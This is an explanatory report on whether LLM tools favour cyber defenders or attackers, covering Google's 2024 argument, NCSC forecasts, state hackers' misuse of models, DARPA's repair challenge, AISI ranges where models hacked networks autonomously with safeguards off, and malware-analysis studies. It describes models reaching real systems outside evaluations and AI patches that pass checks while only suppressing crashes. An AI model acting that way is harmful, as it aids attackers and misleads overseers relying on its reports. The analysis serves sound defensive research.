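# Do LLM Analysis Tools Shift the Cyber Offense–Defense Balance Toward Defenders?

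## Why did Google argue that AI could reverse the defender's dilemma?

Much of cybersecurity consists of reading the programs, log entries and scraps of code that an intrusion leaves behind and working out what they do. Since 2023 security companies have used large language models (LLMs) for some of this reading. LLMs are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text and code, and they can explain, summarize and write both. In February 2024 Google argued that AI could end an advantage that attackers have held over defenders for decades.

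### The analysts' work and the offense–defense balance

Malware analysis means working out what a suspicious program does, whether it is malicious and how to detect it. An analyst can run the program on an isolated machine and watch which files it changes and which servers it contacts, or study the code without running it. Studying the code usually requires reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a program works from its compiled form, without its source code. Compilation turns source code into machine instructions and drops most of the names and comments that made it readable. Malware developers often scramble what remains, so an analyst may have to find the few functions that matter among thousands with meaningless labels.

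Threat intelligence is collected knowledge about attackers, their methods and their targets. Researchers compare the code, servers and victims involved in many attacks and try to link the attacks to a threat actor (a person, criminal group or state body that carries out cyberattacks). They also write the reports and detection rules that other defenders use. Google's teams were tracking hundreds of threat actors and thousands of malware families, according to *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024), the report that set out the company's argument.

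An LLM can help with this work by sorting files and alerts by how dangerous they look, turning plain-English requests into search queries or detection rules, condensing long reports, and explaining suspicious scripts. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, used Google's LLM, Gemini, to investigate criminals who steal cryptocurrency through smart contracts, which are small programs that run on a blockchain. One group with links to North Korea had used thousands of these contracts. Thieves do not publish the source code of their contracts, so Mandiant's analysts had only bytecode, which machines can run but people can barely read. Gemini described what each function was for and commented on the bytecode line by line. The analysts used the descriptions to decide which functions to study first, and reviewed the output before acting on it.

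This kind of help may not favor defenders. The offense–defense balance compares the money, time, and skilled labor that attackers need to succeed (A) with what defenders need to stop them (D). The balance moves toward defenders when A/D rises. An LLM that halves D doubles the ratio if A stays the same, but leaves the ratio unchanged if A also halves, even though every analyst now works twice as fast. Assessing the balance therefore requires measuring uplift, the gain in ability from using AI, for attackers as well as analysts.

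### Google's diagnosis

Google's argument starts from the defender's dilemma, the claim that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender must succeed every time. In *How AI can strengthen digital security*, Venables and Hansen (2024) wrote that there had never been a reliable way to tip that balance. Their post, published on February 16, 2024, just before the Munich Security Conference, launched Google's AI Cyber Defense Initiative and the report.

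Google itself called the usual slogans about the defender's dilemma poorly constructed and often over-simplified. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from 30 countries, points out that attackers commonly have to complete several actions in a row, each of which gives defenders a chance to notice them. If so, the slogans fit the moment of entry better than a whole intrusion. But Google's argument depends on the structural causes that Google saw behind the slogans, not really on the slogans themselves.

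One cause is the age of the internet's foundations. The designers of protocols such as TCP/IP, which moves data between machines, and DNS, which translates names into addresses, focused on reliable delivery and gave little weight to checking who is sending something or what the sender is allowed to do. Engineers have since added security to some protocols, but slowly, because changes can break older systems. Software has also become more complex, and developers cope by adding layers that hide the complexity without removing it. Each layer adds its own flaws. Google conceded that AI would make this worse without intervention, because it helps developers produce more software.

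The two sides are also unequal in resources, attention and information. Most organizations that hold something worth stealing have no IT staff, let alone security specialists. Large companies have them, but these staff must sort through many alerts and prepare for dozens of kinds of attack, while an attacker can concentrate on one target or wait for a mistake. Attackers may also know things that defenders do not. Someone who finds a zero-day, a software flaw for which no fix exists yet, can keep it private and use it for years. However, over 40% of the zero-days that Google discovered in 2022 were variants of flaws that people had already reported, which seems to reflect incomplete repair more than secrecy.

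### The argument

Google argued that AI could help defenders manage complexity because it can examine code and networks too large for any person to hold in mind. Models were already describing in plain language what a file does, spotting misconfigured systems and trimming users' permissions to the ones they need. Google expected later systems to steer developers toward safer choices as they write code, and to help them rewrite old components in memory-safe languages, which rule out the class of bug behind the most severe vulnerabilities. Preventing flaws in this way would make attacks harder everywhere at once, but only as fast as people replace the old code.

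Google made a bolder claim about discovery, that AI could make secret knowledge of software flaws much less valuable. A lone researcher can find a dangerous flaw before the best-resourced companies do, and tell nobody. But if AI came to find such flaws far more thoroughly than people can, developers could run the search inside the build system, which assembles software before release, and remove the flaws before an attacker saw the product. As early evidence, Google reported that Gemini had written new tests for fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. The new tests raised the share of code exercised by up to 30% across more than 120 open-source projects, and exposed a memory error that a single whitespace character could trigger.

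Google knew that some commentators expected the opposite, a surge in zero-day attacks, and it granted that a system that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The two predictions differ mostly over who can search first and how quickly flaws are fixed. Developers can search new code before attackers do, but once code runs on millions of machines, both sides can search it at once, and the defender still has to write a fix, test it and persuade users to install it.

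Google argued that AI should improve the abilities of the least skilled defenders much more than those of attackers, leaving fewer easy targets. Early studies of AI at work had found the largest gains among inexperienced workers and smaller ones among skilled workers. Attackers by definition have at least some skill, while many organizations have no ability to defend themselves at all. Google spoke of putting "a capable security expert" in each of tens of thousands of small organizations. It based this inference on the present population of attackers, but elsewhere in the report it expected AI to enable threat actors with limited resources and capabilities, so whether the argument holds depends partly on these new attackers.

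Google's last argument was that models improve with more and better training data, and security companies have a lot of it. One company can learn in near real time from hundreds or thousands of customers' networks, while few attackers have private collections that could rival even a single developer's. Google called this advantage tenuous and fragile. Some attackers will have better models than some defenders, and attackers can also steal or subvert a defender's model, in which case they would benefit from the data used to train it.

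Together, these ideas lead to what Google called a digital immune system. AI agents, which use tools to carry out a series of actions with little or no human direction, would find a flaw, write a fix, test it, deploy it and share what they learned with other networks. In 2024 Google said that complete self-healing networks did not exist.

### Evidence on repair

An immune system of this kind depends on remediation, which means fixing flaws or removing intruders rather than just finding them. Google cited large gains in malware detection and large savings in analysts' time, but these concern finding and understanding threats. Its one main result on repair was that a Gemini model fixed 15% of the bugs that Google's sanitizers found during testing.

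A sanitizer watches a program as it runs and reports where the program does something forbidden, such as reading memory it does not own. On its security blog, Google (2024) described a pipeline that takes in bugs found this way, prompts an LLM for several candidate fixes, tests them and passes the best one to a human reviewer. Nowakowski adds in a technical report that the bugs came from unit tests (small automatic checks of individual pieces of code) in C/C++, Java and Go, and that the work produced hundreds of patches. If those patches fixed 15% of the bugs, the pool must have held well over a thousand, so the pipeline probably did save engineers time. But it left 85% of the bugs unfixed even under favorable conditions, where the sanitizer had already located each failure, Google controlled the code, and an engineer checked the result.

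Google also pointed to an upcoming test of the idea, the AI Cyber Challenge. In this competition, run by DARPA (the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency), systems had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Of 42 teams in the semifinal, seven reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of the final, reports that the systems ran autonomously for about 143 hours and that each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of LLM credits. The organizers had hidden 63 flaws in real C and Java projects, most of them handmade so that no model could have seen them in training. A system earned points for an input that triggered a flaw and more points for a patch that removed it.

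Together, the seven finalists' systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). These rates use the total from an editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which reduced it from 70. Cybersecurity Dive had reported rates of 77% and 61% based on the earlier total, and Bengio and colleagues later repeated those percentages and mistakenly credited them to one AI system. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. In the final, the average cost was about $152 per task. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, and a later analysis by Zhang and colleagues counted 25, of which the systems patched 12.

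This is much better than 15%, although the two figures measure different things. However, when Zhang and colleagues reran the challenge under laboratory conditions, ordinary parallel fuzzing with no LLM found 34 of the 63 flaws. LLMs helped with harder cases. The finalists' systems solved 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, typically where the triggering input had to follow a complicated format or where the system could see which lines of code had just changed.

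Patches were less dependable. The two highest-scoring teams got about one in six and one in five of their patches wrong. When the researchers gave the same flaws to two simpler coding agents, experts found faults in 38% and 46% of the patches that had passed every automatic check. Some suppressed the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. As long as patches are this unreliable, someone has to review each one, so the speed of repair depends on how many reviewers are available. The systems also ran on large cloud clusters at hundreds of dollars per challenge, far beyond what a single maintainer can set up, which weakens Google's argument about small organizations.

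### Caveats, requests and interests

Google hedged its thesis more than the report's title suggests. It called reversing the dilemma an ambitious goal and said success was "by no means assured." It cautioned that AI would not solve every security problem and that, without careful intervention, attackers' use of it could lead to another arms race that prolonged the dilemma far into the future. Attackers could also exploit badly secured AI tools to break into systems. A month after the launch, Phil Venables, then Google Cloud's security chief, was more confident, telling Cybersecurity Dive that defenders would gain a significant advantage within three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. In the same article, Cybersecurity Dive described most of the report as visionary.

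Much of the report is addressed to governments. Google asked them to let companies keep training models on publicly available data and to share their own security data. It opposed rules that would let users opt out of AI security functions, arguing that one compromised user endangers others on the same network. It wanted public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to be able to buy AI tools quickly, and requirements for human oversight to vary with the risk of the action. The roadmap also proposed limiting attackers' access to data, computing power and advanced AI, including through sanctions on hostile states. Google's own commitments under the initiative were modest by comparison. It committed to $2 million in research grants, support for 17 startups, a wider training program and the free release of Magika, a tool that identifies file types.

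Google sells cloud computing, threat intelligence and AI security products, and several of these requests would help it sell more. In the passage on critical infrastructure, Google asks governments not to inhibit "market access for AI security innovations." Nearly all the report's evidence came from Google's products and internal tests. The DARPA challenge is more independent, although Google, like Anthropic and OpenAI, gave it technical support and $350,000 in model credits for the final. This doesn't refute Google's argument, but it is a reason to give outside measurements more weight than Google's own.

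### Google's position in 2026

Google still makes this argument. *How AI Can Reverse the Defender's Dilemma*, a page on its public policy site that links to its 2026 reports, repeats the 2024 language about a once-in-a-generation moment and adds that AI now helps detect and fix vulnerabilities in seconds. The page replaces the detailed requests of 2024 with broad priorities: AI for cyber defense, secure development of AI, encryption that can withstand future quantum computers, and the integrity of software supply chains.

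Google's security staff have since been more guarded. In February, Rosenblatt (2026) asked in *How AI can boost defenders* whether attackers had the advantage and, if so, for how long. Two months later, in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, deSouza (2026), still concluded that code will eventually be harder to exploit than ever, but warned of "a critical window of risk" before then. He expected AI to let attackers of all skill levels write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 argument, which assumed that attackers had less to gain from AI because they were already competent. He advised automating patching and the handling of alerts, and closed with a list of Google products for doing so. A Google white paper calls manual patching unsustainable against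 threats that can identify thousands of vulnerabilities in minutes.

Google also uses AI to fix vulnerabilities. *Google DeepMind unveils CodeMender, an AI agent that autonomously patches software vulnerabilities* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reports that by October 2025 the agent had submitted 72 security fixes to open-source projects while still in research. Google has since connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source software, which sends each confirmed crash and the relevant source code straight to the agent. The company kept fuzzing as the first step because AI scanners working alone raise many false alarms and continuous scanning with the best models costs more than most projects can afford.

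In November 2026, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks and offered a Gemini-based product, AI Threat Defense, in response. Two months earlier, Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, announced the Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners limited access to Google's cyber defense tools. Limiting access makes the tools harder for attackers to obtain, as the 2024 roadmap recommended, but for now it presumably also excludes most of the small organizations without security staff, on whose needs Google had based its argument about expertise.

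## What did the NCSC, Microsoft and OpenAI report about attackers, and what has happened since?

Google expected unskilled defenders to gain more from AI than attackers would. Three weeks before Google made that argument, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had forecast how much attackers would gain. The NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and advises British organizations on security. Its forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out on January 24, 2024, and combined classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. On February 14, Microsoft and OpenAI described what five state-affiliated groups had done with language models.

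### The forecast of January 2024

The NCSC words its judgments using a scale shared by British intelligence analysts, in which each term stands for a range of probabilities. "Almost certain" means about 95% or more, "highly likely" about 80% to 90%, and "likely" about 55% to 75%. A "realistic possibility" is about 40% to 50%, "unlikely" means about 25% to 35%, and a "remote chance" is 5% or less.

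The NCSC's main judgment was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. "Almost certainly" is the highest level on this scale. The NCSC expected the increase to come from attackers improving their existing methods. It judged that every type of threat actor was already using AI to some degree, and that criminals' use of it would likely add to ransomware, in which attackers lock or steal an organization's data and demand payment.

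The NCSC estimated uplift by type of attacker and stage of attack. Its labels, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift," "moderate uplift," "uplift" and "significant uplift."

| Stage of attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organized crime | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
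| Phishing, passwords and other social engineering | Uplift | Uplift | Significant (from low base) |
| Tools such as malware and exploits | Uplift is a realistic possibility | Minimal | Moderate (from low base) |
| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Removing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Social engineering means manipulating people into giving up access or information, usually through deceptive messages called phishing. The NCSC expected the least skilled attackers to gain most here, because a language model can write a fluent message without the spelling and translation mistakes that often expose phishing. The qualification "from low base" matters because the table records change, and a novice after a significant improvement may still be far less capable than a government team after a moderate one. But many more people could now attempt an intrusion, and the NCSC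 expected the number of compromised devices and accounts to rise as a result. Google expected a similar pattern among defenders.

The NCSC said AI might generate malware that current security filters miss, but only if it was trained on good exploit data. It saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had enough of that data. It thought more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025 and expected them to be limited to attackers with money, data and expertise in both AI and hacking. The NCSC's text and table don't quite agree on who would benefit. According to the text, any limited uplift in developing malware and exploits would highly likely be confined to people who were already capable, but the table lists a moderate uplift in tools for the least skilled group and a minimal one for the middle group. This may partly be because beginners start from a low base, so getting a simple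 program working is a large improvement for them even though it isn't advanced.

The NCSC asked only how AI would change the effectiveness of attacks, so none of these judgments concerns the offense–defense balance. It did write that defensive AI would offset the effect through better detection and more secure design, but added that more work was needed to understand by how much. A policy note at the front of the document also mentions AI that spots malicious emails and sorts alerts. The forecast is compatible with Google's thesis, because attacks can grow in number and impact while defenders improve even faster.

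The NCSC also assumed that no major AI breakthrough would occur within the two years. It proposed that an increase in the number, complexity and impact of attacks would be a sign that attackers had harnessed AI. This is a weak test because attacks can increase for reasons unrelated to AI, and good defenses can hide a real gain in attackers' abilities.

### Five groups on the companies' own services

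Microsoft started with attackers it already knew. Its threat intelligence staff track more than 300 threat actors, including 160 nation-state groups, partly through the servers and online identities those actors use. The staff collected activity from this infrastructure and passed it to OpenAI, which looked for misuse of its models. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI announced that it had closed the accounts of five groups.

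Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft links to a unit of Russian military intelligence, mostly researched satellite communications and radar, subjects that may relate to the war in Ukraine. It also asked for help with basic scripts. Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, looked for think tanks and experts who study the country, drafted text probably meant for phishing, and asked about publicly known software flaws. Crimson Sandstorm, which has suspected ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, generated phishing emails, including one that pretended to come from an international development agency and one aimed at prominent feminists. It also sought help with code and with avoiding detection.

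The other two groups were Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon researched companies and security tools and worked on scripts. It also translated messages, probably to build relationships with targets. Salmon Typhoon translated technical papers and asked about intelligence agencies and well-known individuals, much as it might have used a search engine. The model refused when the group asked for code with a potentially malicious purpose.

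Microsoft and OpenAI had found no significant attacks using the models they monitored closely, and had not yet seen particularly novel techniques. OpenAI considered this consistent with earlier tests by outside experts, in which GPT-4 gave only limited, incremental help beyond what public non-AI tools offered.

The evidence fits the NCSC's forecast fairly well, since most of the requests involved research, language and simple code. But it covers only accounts that the companies detected on services they could monitor. A group that connected through servers unknown to Microsoft, or ran an openly available model on its own machines, would not appear in the reports. Microsoft called the five groups a sample, chosen to illustrate techniques that defenders should track, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not stop every instance of misuse. All five groups were state-affiliated, so the reports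 contain almost nothing about the less-skilled criminals for whom the NCSC had forecast the largest gains.

Even for the accounts they found, the companies could see requests and answers but often not what happened next. They described phishing text as "likely" meant for a campaign without reporting how many people fell for it. They also could not compare a group's results with what it would have achieved unaided, so the reports show that attackers used the models but not how much the models helped them. The companies had a commercial interest in the finding that their models made little difference to attackers, and Microsoft mentioned its own AI product for defenders in the same post.

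### The NCSC's forecast for 2027

Fifteen months later, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the NCSC placed less weight on phishing. It judged that the most significant development would highly likely come from AI that helps people find software flaws and write exploits for them. Attackers were already exploiting some flaws within days of disclosure, and the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly shorten that time. It still expected AI to improve existing techniques, and only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. It expected most other groups to adapt commercial or openly available models.

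In the same assessment, the NCSC judged that AI would help developers and system owners secure their software, but saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defense by 2027. It therefore judged that there would almost certainly be a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. It also saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if protective measures lagged or stayed the same. The divide is a problem for Google's argument, which depended on AI reaching organizations that have no security staff. It also means that a single offense–defense balance for a whole country may not describe any organization's position well, because a bank with automatic patching and a clinic with ten-year-old software would be on opposite sides of the divide.

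The NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and wrote that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop." It expected these people to automate parts of an attack, which would make their activity harder to track unless defenders also had effective AI assistance. It also warned, "Technical surprise is likely."

### What the companies saw in 2025 and 2026

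Attackers have since moved well beyond the experiments of 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that they had begun to use malware that calls on AI and changes its behavior while it runs.

In March 2026, Microsoft reported that attackers were using AI more extensively than before, but in mostly familiar ways. They used it at every stage, from choosing targets to summarizing stolen data, mostly to produce text, code or media. People still decided on the objectives, the targets and when to act. The clearest case was a North Korean scheme in which workers obtain remote IT jobs under false identities. AI helped them invent applicants, tailor résumés, disguise their accents in interviews, and then write to colleagues and do enough of the work to keep the job. Microsoft had disrupted thousands of accounts tied to such schemes. Attackers do gain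 from this, but much of the gain comes from how useful a language model is to anyone working in a second language, and a refusal to write malware would do little to prevent it.

Another North Korean group, Coral Sleet, had gone further, using agents to build fake company websites, set up servers, and test malware. Still, Microsoft had not seen attackers use agents on a large scale, mainly because the agents were unreliable and risky to depend on during an operation.

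A month later, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) again described a human as typically involved. It also reported one of the few figures on effectiveness, a 54% click rate for AI-assisted phishing messages, compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. Microsoft called this a 450% increase, but 54 is four and a half times 12, which is an increase of 350%. The comparison is hard to interpret because the post doesn't explain how Microsoft identified the AI-assisted campaigns or whether they went to similar people. Attackers who adopt AI early may also be better at phishing to begin with, and a click does not always lead to a compromised account.

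The same post covers Tycoon2FA, a criminal subscription service that sent tens of millions of phishing emails a month. Microsoft linked it to nearly 100,000 compromised organizations since 2023 and, with Europol and other partners, seized 330 of its domains in 2026. Microsoft used the case to argue that AI, like such services, puts sophisticated attackers' abilities within everyone's reach. The NCSC had predicted in 2024 that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools in this way. But Tycoon2FA mainly shows how well the criminal market already worked, and Microsoft doesn't separate AI's contribution from other factors.

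Google published its next major findings in May 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins and the group's own research as well as on misuse of Gemini, so it covered more than the accounts on one service. It described the first zero-day exploit that the group believed an attacker had developed with AI, though using the exploit still required a valid password. Criminals had planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google found it first and worked with the software's maker to fix the flaw, which may have prevented the attack.

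Google inferred with high confidence that the criminals had used AI, because the code had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. These clues can't show how much the model contributed to the discovery. Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini and did not name another model. In 2025 the NCSC had associated AI-assisted zero-days with skilled attackers who could fine-tune a model or build their own. Without knowing which model these criminals used, it is hard to tell whether attackers still need that skill.

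Other cases in the tracker concern scale. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check exploits, work that Google thought would be impractical without AI. A suspected Chinese group used agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform, apparently with little human oversight. Google described a transition to "industrial-scale" use, though attackers still used AI most often for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary people do. Google also found attackers buying anonymous access to the best models through professional resellers and automated sign-ups. Account monitoring, which produced the 2024 findings, is therefore a less complete guide to attackers' use than it was then.

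### Signs of a rise in Britain

By autumn 2026 the NCSC was describing AI's present effects as well as its future ones. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reported on November 3 that the agency's head, Richard Horne, saw a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in attacks because AI could find long-tolerated flaws at great scale. Software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates, but experts had not yet seen a matching increase in exploitation.

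Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agent software designed for authorized security testing. Attackers ran this software on cheap, capable open models or on models accessed through illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they gave attackers no ability that a typical threat actor lacked, and none of the weaknesses exploited was new.

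The two November statements can both be true. Attackers may be using AI for intrusions they would otherwise have carried out by hand, so AI-assisted attacks would rise faster than the total. The rise may also be too recent to appear in broader figures. In either case, the NCSC's 2024 prediction that old techniques would become more efficient has held up well. These incidents, and later a laboratory test, cast more doubt on its view that agents would remain an aid to skilled people.

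### The test of December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range representing a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* puts the time people would need to complete the range at about 20 hours.

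On December 1, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest range without human help. AISI's designers had put weak paths into earlier ranges for models to find. They put none into Zero Energy because they wanted to learn whether a model could find its own way through a company network whose design had passed a security review, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

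GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, with median times of 15.4 and 42.6 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer.

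Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect what the public could do with the released versions. No security team was watching the network. A setup mistake also gave the models extra access at the start, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes as a head start. The recorded times and costs are therefore probably lower than the intended network would have required.

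The result still fits poorly with the NCSC's forecast of May 2025. Before the end of 2026, models had carried out a long and difficult intrusion with no human guiding them, on a network that followed many of the recommended practices. This doesn't strictly refute the forecast, because "unlikely" left room for about a one-in-three chance and the NCSC was writing about attacks by real threat actors from beginning to end. AISI's ranges have started after the attacker already has some access to the network, so they leave out choosing a victim, getting in, and using the stolen data afterward. But the technical reason for thinking that skilled people would have to stay involved is now much weaker.

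The 12 successes were all against one network, so they don't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra would reliably defeat others. They also don't show how often defenders would have noticed it. An intruder that tries many things over 15 hours may set off alarms, and a person who sees them can disconnect a machine or reset passwords. In July 2026 AISI noted that its ranges didn't penalize models for triggering alerts, so models had little incentive to avoid detection.

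However, many real networks are easier targets than Zero Energy. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. The article mainly covered an NCSC official's argument that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, writing that progress in the best models changes every organization's risk calculation.

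Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, partly determine how soon attackers get comparable models without safeguards. In July AISI estimated that open models trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so if that gap held, an open model could match it between March and June 2027. But AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would reproduce the large jumps the leading models had made since February.

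## How much do LLM tools help people who analyze malware?

AISI's tests measured what models can do for an attacker. How much models help malware analysts depends on which part of the analysis the model takes over.

### One file, from arrival to detection rule

In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* described an AI agent that reverse engineers files to determine whether they are malicious. One of its examples is a Windows program built to disable antivirus software.

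Malware analysis starts with triage, in which automated tools identify the file's type and structure and pick out areas that deserve a closer look. Other tools map the paths the program can take through its code, and a decompiler turns the machine instructions into code that resembles the source. The result is readable, but most functions lack meaningful names.

A language model saves the most time here, because it can read a function in seconds and propose a name and a summary. In Microsoft's example, one function held a list of processes that belong to security products, such as avp.exe and 360Tray.exe. It called another function that shut down any running process whose name matched. An analyst who reads summaries of these two functions knows where to look first. The summaries are fairly easy to check, because the list and the instruction that ends a process are both visible in the code.

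The model mistook a different function for a defense against analysts' debugging tools. The function triggered two software interrupts (instructions that hand control to the operating system), but this was weak evidence because Windows programs also use one of them to shut down after an internal error. Project Ire keeps a log of the evidence for each claim, and a separate checking tool compared this claim with statements from Microsoft's reverse engineers and marked it as unsupported. Microsoft later fixed the problem by updating the decompiler's rules.

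Once the analyst trusts the account, the last step is to write a detection rule, often in YARA, a language for describing patterns in files. A rule for this program might look for several of the product names together with the bytes of the routine that ends processes. Google expected AI to cut the time needed to write an effective detection rule from minutes or hours to seconds. But an error does the most harm at this step, because the rule runs on every machine the company protects. A rule that matched only the product names could also block a harmless installer that checks for competing antivirus software. If the model had overlooked the function that ends processes, the analyst might have cleared the file and written no rule.

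### Vendor figures from 2023 and 2024

Google's 2024 report took its main figure on malware detection from VirusTotal, a Google service that checks suspicious files. VirusTotal's *How AI is shaping malware analysis* (2023) reported that AI raised the detection rate for malicious scripts by up to 70% over traditional methods alone and improved the identification of exploits by up to 300%. VirusTotal had analyzed hundreds of thousands of samples over six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

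The announcement doesn't name the traditional tools or give their detection rate, so a 70% improvement could mean catching 85 of every 100 malicious scripts instead of 50, or 17 instead of 10. The 70% is also an "up to" figure, so the typical improvement may be much smaller. Nor does the announcement give a false-positive rate, the share of harmless files that the AI wrongly flagged. Adding a second detector can only increase the number of malicious files that at least one detector flags, so the gain means little without the number of extra false alarms.

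Google's other figure, a 51% time saving for incident analysts, is for writing rather than malware analysis. On its security blog that April, Google (2024) reported that an LLM saved analysts this much time in drafting summaries of security incidents for executives and other teams, based on a sample of 300. In a blind comparison of 50 summaries by people and 50 by an LLM, security staff rated the LLM's 10% higher. But when the notes on an incident were very short, the model made up most of the summary, so Google stopped using it for inputs under 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). In the post, Google doesn't explain how it timed the drafting, or whether the 51% allows for the human review that every draft required.

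Google researchers later tested the same task more carefully, and the model did worse. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) used 50 real incidents and 18 Google analysts. The analysts preferred the human summary to the unaided model's in 61% of comparisons. The model left out important details in 35% of cases and introduced factual errors in 42%.

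Summaries that analysts edited from a model's draft did much better. Two other analysts preferred them to the original human summaries in 77% of comparisons. Some of that preference may reflect extra care, since the originals were written during ordinary work and the edited versions during an experiment. Participants needed a median of about three minutes to write a summary, with or without a draft, whereas Google had earlier estimated nearly an hour for a thorough one. That gap makes it hard to convert the 51% into hours saved.

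### Novices and experts in a controlled study

Better evidence on reverse engineering comes from *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. The study recorded over 109 hours of work by 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts. Each participant analyzed two programs of 26 functions, one of them, chosen at random, with an LLM's help and the other without. The LLM tool could summarize functions, rename them and their variables, recognize known algorithms, look for vulnerabilities and answer free-form questions. Participants then explained in writing how someone could obtain a secret that the program protected. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8, and the study calculated each participant's rate of understanding by dividing the score by the minutes spent.

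With the LLM, novices' rate rose from about 0.04 to about 0.07 points per minute (a gain of about 98% before rounding), so they needed roughly half as long for each point. The study found no statistically significant difference between their rate and the experts'. This doesn't show that the two groups were equal, because with 24 people in each, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The novices had two years of experience on average, so the result doesn't establish how much a model would help an organization with no security staff. People learning to break into software could presumably gain as much as these novices did.

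Experts gained little overall from the LLM. Those who used it got through standard algorithms they could already recognize, such as Base64 decoding, more than twice as fast as those without it. But they took at least three times as long on two functions written specially for these programs.

The clearest harm came from asking the model to find vulnerabilities. Three participants reported buffer overflows that did not exist (a buffer overflow is a flaw in which a program writes data past the memory reserved for it). The model had suggested one to each of them, in a different function each time, and they spent well over twice the average time on those functions. People who used this feature more also tended to score lower. Misunderstandings overall were no more common with the LLM, appearing in ten write-ups with it and ten without, but only LLM users described things that were not in the program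 at all.

The LLM also added clutter. It increased the number of names, comments and data types that participants recovered, from 41 to 67 for novices and from 54 to 84 for experts. Participants who added more of these labels by hand understood the programs better, but the number of labels the model added did not correlate with understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that naming a function helps because it makes the analyst decide what the function does. It could also be that understanding a function makes it easier to name. Still, the most common habit associated with faster understanding was asking the LLM for a summary and then renaming the function by hand.

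Neither program was malicious or contained the deliberate scrambling that malware developers use to make analysis harder. Participants couldn't run the programs, which probably slowed everyone down. The models dated from 2024 (most participants' options included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and they helped less with functions longer than about 40 lines.

### Nine models on the same two programs

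In October 2026, several of the same researchers tested models working without a human analyst. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine newer models the same programs and decompiler and ran each model five times per program. They scored the results on seven points of understanding and compared them with those of the ten people who had the highest rates of understanding on each program.

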